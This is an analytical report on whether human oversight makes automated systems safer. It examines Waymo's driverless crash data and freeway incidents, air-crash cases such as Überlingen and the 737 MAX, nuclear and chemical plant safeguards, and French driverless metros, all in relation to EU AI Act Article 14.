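Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 injury crashes avoided. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the reduction was 95%.

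The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same types of road, including drunk, tired and texting drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It says it would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers or taxi drivers, but nobody publishes the mileage needed.

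The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles alone don't explain the gap.

Waymo also scales up the human rate to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. Leaving the correction out would be unfair to Waymo, which must report even minor crashes.

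The analysis leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles there for a comparison. It also can't yet show whether driverless cars reduce deaths, which are too rare to compare even over 271 million miles.

Waymo produced these figures itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. It publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculations. IIHS separately analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which remaining crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, only 22% met that standard.

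Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

The two injury figures, 81% and 82%, are almost identical, but they aren't fully independent because both use crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that it supplied. However, IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count, and the effect is too large for modest errors in the mileage to explain.

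### Better than a driver, or better without a supervisor?

Waymo's data strongly support the claim that the machine drives better than a typical human on city streets. They provide almost no evidence about whether the same machine has fewer crashes without a supervisor than with one, although people often take these results as evidence that removing the human makes a car safer.

The data show that the system's error rate (e in the break-even formula) is low. They don't show how many errors a supervisor would catch (d) or how often the supervisor would spoil a correct action (f), for example by braking needlessly.

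The IIHS study comes close to a direct comparison of driverless and supervised cars. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 while a person supervised. But companies don't have to report how many miles they drive under supervision, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars. Even a rate could mislead, because companies tend to put supervisors in cars that run new software or drive in new cities, and to take them out once the car performs well. Supervised cars might therefore crash more often even if every supervisor made the car safer.

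There are plausible arguments for and against having a supervising driver. At Waymo's current rate, a full-time supervisor in a car averaging 20 mph would go about 37 years between injury crashes. Few people could stay ready for that long, because attention fades when errors are rare. Supervisors also couldn't prevent every crash they saw coming. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and a supervisor can do little when another car hits theirs from behind.

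Having a supervisor can also make the machine worse if engineers leave out a safeguard because they expect a person to step in. Uber did this with emergency braking. But an attentive supervisor might catch the unusual mistakes that the machine makes and people don't, as one of Uber's safety drivers did when avoiding a head-on collision.

Waymo could settle much of this by publishing supervised mileage and crashes for the same software in the same districts. It could also simulate what the car would have done without each takeover. This would show how many takeovers prevented a crash and how many caused trouble, both of which go into the formula.

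### The California freeway ban

The strongest recent case for a person at the wheel comes from incidents on California freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" to the public and barred them from all the state's freeways. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

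Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software, made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered such a zone, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

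*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, despite the fix, Waymo's cars had eleven more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The company recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its driverless fleet. A second recall on the same day dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Waymo had already corrected that fault, but at the end of November its only remedy for the closed lanes was still to keep its cars off freeways.

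A competent driver would have recognised most of these closures. Cones and patrol cars are easy to see, and a supervisor would often have had several seconds to brake, far more time than Uber's design left its operator at the end. The mistakes also came in clusters because every car runs the same software. Seven Waymo cars made this mistake on the same day, whereas when one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well get it right.

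The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes with injuries. A car that drives at speed past road workers and hits nobody wouldn't be counted. The ban shows that a low average crash rate can hide a dangerous weakness in one kind of situation, but it doesn't show that supervised cars would be safer overall.

The department barred Waymo's cars from the California freeways where they had failed, and Waymo suspended freeway driving elsewhere too. Neither put people back behind the wheel. Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following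 series of troubling incidents*). Restricting where a system operates is often better than adding an overseer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote agents who answer questions when the company's driverless cars request help. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents work from two US states and two cities in the Philippines, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

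These agents see a situation only after the car has sent a request, so they are not on the loop in the usual sense. They can help a car that has stopped in front of something confusing, but if a car drives into a closed lane without sending a request, they can't help unless some other alarm alerts them.

Remote agents also cannot prevent a sudden collision. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

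Remote staff can also introduce errors. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. In its preliminary account, the NTSB also notes that the local school district has reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, so this agent's mistake is unlikely to be the whole problem. In this case, though, the car had stopped correctly and a person's answer set it moving again, which is the same kind of harm as a wrong override.

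The case also weakens the assurance that cars ignore bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned in 2026 gave this assurance but refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help. The report criticises Waymo because its overseas agents, who make up half of the remote workforce, need a driving licence only from the country where they work, and because messages take longer to reach them (about 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 in the US). The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent is advising a stationary car, and it matters much more whether the agent knows the school bus rules where the car is.

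Waymo's cars had this help available throughout, so the company's crash data don't show how the cars would perform without any human help.

### What EU law asks

None of these cars would fall directly under Article 14 in Europe. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the laws on the type-approval of motor vehicles, in which an authority checks a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. An AI safety component in a car can count as high-risk, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by Section B, and Article 14 isn't one of them. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles, as it must for civil aviation.

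Vehicle rules are in some ways more concrete than Article 14. UN Regulation No 171, which the EU applies, requires the system in a Level 2 car to monitor the driver's attention and warn the driver if it lapses. A warning after a few seconds of inattention is more likely to bring a driver's eyes back to the road than the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for.

The main text for cars without a driver is Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. It allows a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle to, for example, tell it to begin a manoeuvre to stop safely, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes. The operator may not drive the vehicle, and the automated system must keep control of the driving throughout. Waymo's remote advice resembles this arrangement, but Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, which seems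 hard to fit within the EU definition.

The regulation includes a remote operator only where the manufacturer's safety concept calls for one. The car itself must be able to reach a safe state when something fails, so its safety can't depend on a remote operator noticing in time. National traffic law, not type-approval, determines whether a car may carry passengers in a particular country, and it can require more human involvement. Since 2021, Germany has required that a human "technical supervisor" be available to deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve its manoeuvres from outside.

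## Aircraft: when pilots and automatic systems disagree

Pilots have worked with automatic systems for decades, and accident investigators have reconstructed some of the conflicts between them second by second. Three cases bear on whether people or automatic systems should make the final decision: a mid-air collision over southern Germany, a system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

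The systems in all three are conventional automation, not AI, because they follow rules written by engineers and learned nothing from data. They are still useful evidence about overrides, since a pilot who gets an unexpected command faces much the same choice whether it comes from written rules or a trained model. The comparison probably makes AI look better than it should, because pilots can at least study a conventional system's rules in advance, provided they know the system exists.

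### Überlingen: a crew that followed the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both planes carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which doesn't depend on the controller.

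A TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance, altitude and closing speed. If a collision looks possible, it calls out "traffic, traffic". If the danger remains, it gives a spoken command to climb or descend, known as a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have the system, their units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves, so this coordination can fail if one crew does the opposite of what its unit commands.

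German investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS calls "traffic, traffic" | TCAS calls "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 seconds | The controller begins an instruction to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 seconds | The crew starts to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew complies |
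| 33 seconds | The copilot points out the climb command; the captain replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 seconds | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 seconds | | The crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
| 8 seconds | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 seconds | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

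All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had hesitated. Thirty seconds before the collision, the pilot at the controls pulled back and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller repeated the instruction a second later, and the pilot soon pushed the nose down again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

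The controller did not know what TCAS had commanded and was working in bad conditions. BFU found that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, adds that this controller was working two screens with the phones out of order and did not know that warning systems were offline.

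The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either plan would probably have worked by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, as had the Boeing, so if either aircraft had stayed level, the other would have passed well beneath it.

The Tupolev's crew ignored a correct command from TCAS, but the rules had not settled what they should do. BFU called the regulations on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The system's pilot's guide described it as a "back-up" to air traffic control, according to *Überlingen* on MiGFlug, a commercial aviation blog. A reasonable pilot could take that to mean that the controller came first. Yet according to investigators quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's design required pilots to follow an advisory even if this meant departing from the controller's instructions.

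In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, changed its rules so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, makes an exception for more basic dangers such as hitting the ground.

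ICAO had good reasons to favour TCAS. The system measures the other aircraft's position directly and can coordinate both manoeuvres within seconds, whereas a controller has to speak to each crew in turn and learns about an advisory only when a pilot reports it. But crews do not always follow the rule. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported on a near miss in which one crew followed its advisory at first but then obeyed the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Engineers have improved the TCAS software to make it better at reversing its commands when one crew moves the wrong way, so the system depends less on both crews obeying.

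### The F-16: a system that takes over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. These crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force's research laboratory. To prevent these crashes, the Air Force has equipped F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014.

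The system compares the aircraft's position and movement with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. The system takes control only when this path is about to come within a set distance of the ground. It then flies this emergency manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

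The pilot doesn't have to approve the manoeuvre but can cancel it with a switch on the control stick. Defence Blog also notes that the protection works when a pilot is distracted or unconscious.

Auto GCAS waits so long because pilots would switch it off if it kept interrupting low-level flying. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, says the system is designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. An alert pilot will almost always have pulled up by that point, so disagreements are rare, and when one does occur, the pilot has probably made a mistake.

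Auto GCAS made its first save when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before the jet would have hit the ground, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a training flight, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. The student and his instructor later visited Edwards Air Force Base, where engineers had tested the system. According to the base's account of the visit, two men had died in a crash there in 2001, in a jet without Auto GCAS.

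The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The *Auto GCAS* page from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, apparently a later count. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Each count relies on a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt when an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground. The counts leave out needless activations, so they show the system's benefits but not its drawbacks.

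Here the machine supervises the person, which reverses the usual roles. If Auto GCAS had needed the student's approval to act, the student would almost certainly have died.

### The 737 MAX: a system the pilots had never heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they are mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to make it feel like the older models. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019), a pilot's analysis, explains that Boeing wanted to avoid a new type certificate and additional pilot training. If the nose rose to a dangerous angle relative to the oncoming air, MCAS would move the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

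Each aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, soon after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots could counter each push with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

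Indonesia's investigators said that "the aircraft flight manual and flight crew training did not include information about MCAS," as quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Boeing had followed guidance from the US aviation regulator in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing also hadn't examined what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated in error, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

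Going by AirInsight's times, the flight recorders covered 11 minutes and 38 seconds in the air, and the pilots spent much of that time confused by conflicting readings. They had seconds to respond to each push and several minutes to work out the cause, but they had no description of MCAS to help them.

The pilots of flight 610 could have stopped it with two switches between their seats, which cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but they never used them. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, used the switches with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

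A little over four months later, on 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. This crew was better informed than the first, because after the Lion Air crash Boeing and the US regulator had warned airlines about the symptoms and pointed pilots to the procedure for cutting the power. The Ethiopian pilots cut it, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail surface back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died about six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

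Of the five abilities listed in Article 14(4), the Lion Air pilots most obviously lacked an understanding of what the system can and cannot do (point (a)). They had never heard of the system, so they could not monitor it. They also lacked the means to interpret what was happening (point (c)). A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but Boeing had mistakenly left it inactive on most MAX aircraft, including this one.

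The crews had only a weak form of the override power in point (d), because each correction lasted a few seconds. They also had the stop control in point (e), but the Lion Air crew didn't recognise that they needed it, and the Ethiopian crew used it too late. Automation bias, in point (b), doesn't explain either crash. Both crews fought the system, so training them not to trust machines too much wouldn't have helped.

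Albright worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better pilot training. The earlier Lion Air flight supports part of that argument, because its crew dealt with the fault. But that crew had an extra person to help, and an aircraft shouldn't need one to survive the failure of a single sensor. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once each time the angle gets too high, and never to push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back. Regulators also required training on the system. These changes make the override more useful and reduce the need for it.

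### When should the pilot have the last word?

Four differences between the episodes explain most of the outcomes:

| | Überlingen | F-16 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 36 seconds after the command | A second or two, or none for an unconscious pilot | Seconds for each push, minutes in total |
| Better information | TCAS | Auto GCAS | The pilots, who had a second set of readings but could not tell which to trust |
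| Is the automatic system independent of the fault? | Yes, it did not rely on the controller | Mostly: it does not rely on the pilot but shares the flight controls | No, the faulty sensor set it off |
| Could the crew understand it? | Yes, but the rules on obeying it conflicted | Yes, it performs one known manoeuvre | No |

The simple rule that a human must always be able to override the automatic system gives a different result in each of these three episodes. The episodes can't show how often pilots are right to override, because a correct override on an ordinary flight seldom leads to a published investigation.

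The rule that people must be able to override a system is right for the 737 MAX. MCAS was acting on a false reading, and the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight, which landed safely, would have had a much worse chance without the cut-off switches. Both crews that crashed had the same switches, but one didn't know when to use them, and the other used them when the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to help.

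For the F-16, the rule does no harm as long as it only requires that the pilot be able to override the system. The aircraft pulls up unless the pilot deliberately cancels the recovery. What happens when nobody acts matters more here than who can overrule whom. A provider choosing this default should assume that the overseer may be unable to respond.

The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had the power to override TCAS and wrongly used it at the controller's request, with fatal results. The rule wouldn't have helped them choose between TCAS and the controller. It also doesn't account for the second aircraft, whose crew was relying on the Tupolev to follow its own TCAS instruction. When two automatic systems have coordinated their actions, overriding one can make the other's action dangerous, even if the person overriding it has a reasonable plan.

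After the collision, ICAO left pilots in control of the aircraft. They can still disobey TCAS, and may have to if a mountain is in the way, but in nearly every other case they must follow it. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be *able* to disregard or override an output. It does not clearly prevent a deployer from instructing them to follow the system in defined emergencies, so ICAO's rule seems compatible with it.

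A better rule would keep an off switch wherever a fault in the automatic system could cause the harm, and would settle in advance whose instruction prevails in each situation. Neither part is enough alone, as the two cases show. Pilots of the 737 MAX had the switch but had not been given the knowledge to use it, and at Überlingen there were two competent sources of instructions but no agreement on which took priority.

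### The aviation agency's levels of AI

The Act does not cover purely military aircraft such as the F-16. Civil aviation law, like the law on cars, is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, so Article 14's requirements can apply to civil aircraft only through new aviation rules, which Article 108 provides for.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

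In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels, numbered 0 to 3. The concept paper that EASA issued in 2024 splits levels 1 to 3 further, by how much authority the human user keeps:

| Level | What the AI system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | Not rated |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
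| 1B | Helps the user make a decision | Full |
| 2A (cooperation) | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B (collaboration) | Makes some decisions and acts on them while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

At both forms of level 2, the user must be able to override the system at any time. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that one example in the 2024 paper is a system that steers an aircraft along taxiways while the crew watches and can disconnect it. Making an override safe is fairly easy in this case, because an aircraft on the ground can usually just stop.

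These levels apply to systems that use AI, so they don't cover the three systems above. If they did, TCAS would resemble level 1B, where the user has "full" authority, because it only gives commands and the pilots carry them out. But in practice the rules leave the pilots almost no choice. The table's authority column would be more informative if it listed what users are allowed to do as well as what they can do.

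EASA's 2026 paper says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. If regulators had pressed Boeing on this question, its three-second assumption would have been hard to defend. EASA's 2024 paper also says that the agency would not at first accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components.

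Level 3 is newer. The draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment in June covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog article on the draft, describes two ways EASA hopes to reconcile such operations with Article 14. Under "remote oversight", a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so nobody steps in if the system fails without raising one. Under "delegated oversight", an independent technical system monitors the operation instead of a person.

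Like Auto GCAS, delegated oversight uses a safeguard that doesn't wait for a human. It is harder to reconcile with Article 14(1), under which a second system can't replace human overseers. EASA may have more freedom to allow it, because aviation rules only have to take the article into account.

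## Industrial plants and driverless metros

Engineers who design nuclear and chemical plants must decide, for each fault they can foresee, whether they may rely on a person to handle it. Their rules are mostly older than modern AI and far more specific than Article 14. As in aviation, nearly all the automation is conventional.

### The first 30 minutes after a nuclear fault

When something fails in a nuclear power station, automatic systems shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling. Nuclear regulators in western Europe, including Germany's, expect designers to ensure that the plant stays safe for about 30 minutes even if the operators do nothing. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide from the UK nuclear regulator, ONR, for its inspectors, explains why. Operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms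 and don't yet know what has happened. The risk falls as they get time to think.

The 30-minute figure is a convention. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need, which would differ for every fault and plant. It works as a minimum. Suppose that after a certain fault, cooling water must start flowing within 35 minutes of the first alarm. Operators need 12 minutes to work out the problem and 8 minutes to open a valve, so they would probably finish after 20. But the designer may not assume that they start opening the valve before minute 30, and so finish before minute 38. The designer therefore has to automate the valve. If operators needed 40 minutes to work out the problem, the designer would have to assume that they start opening the valve at minute 40.

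The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 60 minutes as an example for work that requires somebody to walk to equipment out in the plant. But ONR accepts that a crane driver may respond to an alarm in much less than half an hour, because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. A supervisor of an AI system who has one obvious action available is in a similar position, if they are paying attention.

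During the 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system early or step in if it doesn't work. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a safety system that is responding correctly to a continuing danger signal. The same rule applies to a baggage screener who may stop extra bags but can't cancel an alarm. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and about half of the reactor core melted.

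The same lock would have been disastrous on the 737 MAX, where a false sensor reading set off the automatic system. It suits a reactor better because a needless shutdown usually costs only money, and because reactor protection systems normally compare several sensors before acting. Whether people should be able to cancel an automatic action therefore depends heavily on how much harm that action does when it is wrong.

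When a design relies on operators, the IAEA also requires the designers to assess "the potential for an operator to worsen an event sequence". Article 14 has no such requirement.

The rule covers only the faults that a plant's designers plan for, not the severe accidents beyond them, and ONR judges non-compliant older plants case by case. ONR has also opened a consultation on *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition of the principles behind the guide.

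### Layers of protection in chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries use a more flexible method, called layer-of-protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event begins, such as a tank starting to overfill. They list the safeguards, or layers, that could stop it from becoming an accident, and multiply the event's frequency by the chance that each one fails. A person who answers an alarm can count as one of these layers.

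Multiplying only works if the layers meet certain conditions. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a paper for chemical engineers, requires a layer to be specific, dependable, independent and auditable. For an operator guarding a tank against overfilling, "specific" means a particular alarm calls for a particular action, such as closing the inlet valve. The operator is dependable if they have the time and training to do it, and independent if whatever caused the overfilling, or disabled another layer, doesn't also stop them from responding. To make the layer auditable, the company has to test the alarm, run drills and keep records, so that an inspector can check whether the claimed failure rate is believable.

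The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a typical failure chance of 1 in 10 for an operator who has to take the correct action in a well-designed system. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regularly monitors all three, may be able to claim 1 in 100 at best. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if a company claims that an alarm reduces risk by a factor of more than 10, the alarm becomes part of a "safety instrumented system", and the company has to show that the whole chain, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve, meets a stricter standard.

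Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years. The operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100:

| Protection | Accidents per year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Operator only | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Automatic shutdown only | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Both, fully independent | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Both, relying on the same sensor | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |

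In the last row, the alarm and the shutdown both depend on one level sensor, which fails 1 time in 200, in addition to the other failures. When it fails, the operator hears no alarm and the shutdown doesn't start. The accident rate is 0.1 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.0006 a year. That is six times the rate for independent layers, even though the sensor is more reliable than either layer.

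Better training hardly helps here. Even if the operator failed only 1 time in 100, the best that HSE would expect, the rate would fall only from 0.0006 to 0.00051. Giving the operator a second sensor of the same quality, without more training, would cut it to about 0.00016. A company that wants more effective oversight should therefore first check where the overseer's information comes from.

Operators share more than sensors with the systems around them. The HSE's research laboratory, HSL (2016), points out that they also run the process they are supposed to protect. The person who should notice that the tank is overfilling may be the one who left the valve open. The operator may also need to close the same valve as the automatic shutdown, so if the valve sticks, both safeguards fail. HSL calls it "problematic" to show that an operator is independent.

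Assuming that an AI system's overseer fails only 1 time in 10, the usual credit for a plant operator, would be a mistake without much stronger evidence. The plant operator gets an alarm from a sensor and follows a written procedure that HSE wants to be simple, obvious and the same every time. An overseer who reviews AI outputs often has no alarm and must notice errors unaided. The experts in *EduPanel* let more than half of the planted errors pass.

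Unlike the automatic shutdown, an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a conference paper on process safety, argues that this can make human response a great safeguard. The sum above leaves this benefit out because it counts only accidents. But the operator can also dismiss a real alarm by mistake. Plants often deal with this by setting the alarm to sound before the automatic shutdown starts. The alarm might sound when a tank is 90% full and the shutdown start at 95%. This gives the operator a chance to fix the problem without a shutdown, and the shutdown still starts if they don't.

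### Metros without drivers

A metro is easier to automate than a car because its trains run on closed track and can nearly always stop safely. The first driverless metro opened in Lille in 1983, according to the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

RATP Group, which runs the Paris metro, distinguishes four grades of automation. At grade 2, the train drives itself, but a driver works the doors, authorises each departure, watches the track and handles anything unexpected. At grade 4, nobody needs to be on board, and a control centre supervises the trains.

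Several safeguards replace the driver. Train protection keeps trains apart and brakes any that go too fast. On many lines, doors along the platform edge open only when a train has stopped behind them. Nuremberg's driverless lines use cameras and radar to watch the platforms, and sensors to detect people who enter the tunnels. These systems respond to danger automatically, and control room staff mostly deal with what remains, such as a stranded train or a passenger who needs help.

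France is a good place to look for evidence because it has 14 driverless metro lines and 17 with drivers, all under the same safety authority, STRMTG. The driverless lines carried 43% of metro trips in 2024. *Rapport annuel 2024*, STRMTG's yearly safety review (Fasquel, 2025), counts four deaths that year in 2.6 billion trips on metros and the RER, the Paris region's express railway. All four were at the platform edge. The count excludes suicides, homicides and sudden illness.

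Fasquel also describes four fatal cases individually, one of which began with sudden illness and so probably falls outside the count. All four happened on Paris lines with drivers and without platform doors. Even an attentive driver can do little when someone falls just in front of a train. In two of the cases, a person fell onto the track as a train was arriving, and the driver made an emergency stop but could not prevent the death.

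Drivers also make mistakes. In October 2024, a train left Belleville station on line 11 with a woman's coat and skirt caught in its doors. The driver could have seen her from the cab but had skipped the required check before departure. Passengers stopped the train with the emergency handles.

### How much do the platform doors explain?

Comparing France's driverless and driver-operated metro lines doesn't show whether removing drivers saves lives, because most of the driverless lines also have platform doors, which most of the driver-operated lines lack. Fasquel warns that lines differ so much in their trains, platforms and equipment that ranking networks by safety would be meaningless.

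Platform doors clearly reduce intrusions onto the track. In 2024 operators recorded 4,280 deliberate intrusions on lines without doors and 79 on lines with them. Lines with doors carried very roughly 30% of trips, so their rate per trip was about twenty times lower. For 2019, STRMTG (2020) reported 5,431 intrusions on lines without doors and 24 on lines with them. The true numbers are higher, since operators report only the intrusions they notice. Still, doors that keep out most people who are trying to reach the track should also stop most people who stumble towards it.

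Newer track probably explains much less. Bad track could cause derailments, but all the French lines together had only 22 in the ten years to 2024, and from 2016 onwards derailments caused injuries in only one year. Most deaths came from falls onto the track or between the train and the platform. A new line may still be safer for other reasons, such as straighter platforms that leave smaller gaps.

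Among metros that run on rubber tyres, passengers fall over inside the train more often on lines with drivers than on driverless ones, a difference that platform doors can't explain. One possible reason is that computers brake more smoothly. But such falls are much rarer on the VAL, a type of small driverless train used in Lille, Toulouse and elsewhere, than on other driverless metros, so the design of the train may account for much of the gap between lines with and without drivers.

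A fair test would compare lines with and without drivers but with the same platform doors and similar trains. This is partly possible, because Lyon has two driverless lines without platform doors, and line 13 in Paris has drivers and platform doors at some stations. Deaths are so rare that the comparison would have to use falls and near misses. Paris also converted lines 1 and 4 from drivers to full automation, but it added platform doors at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

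On the available evidence, driverless metros can be very safe, and platform doors probably account for most of their advantage in preventing deaths. A city could install these doors and still keep its drivers. The doors add 4 to 15 seconds per stop, according to *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros* by Barron, Canavan and colleagues.

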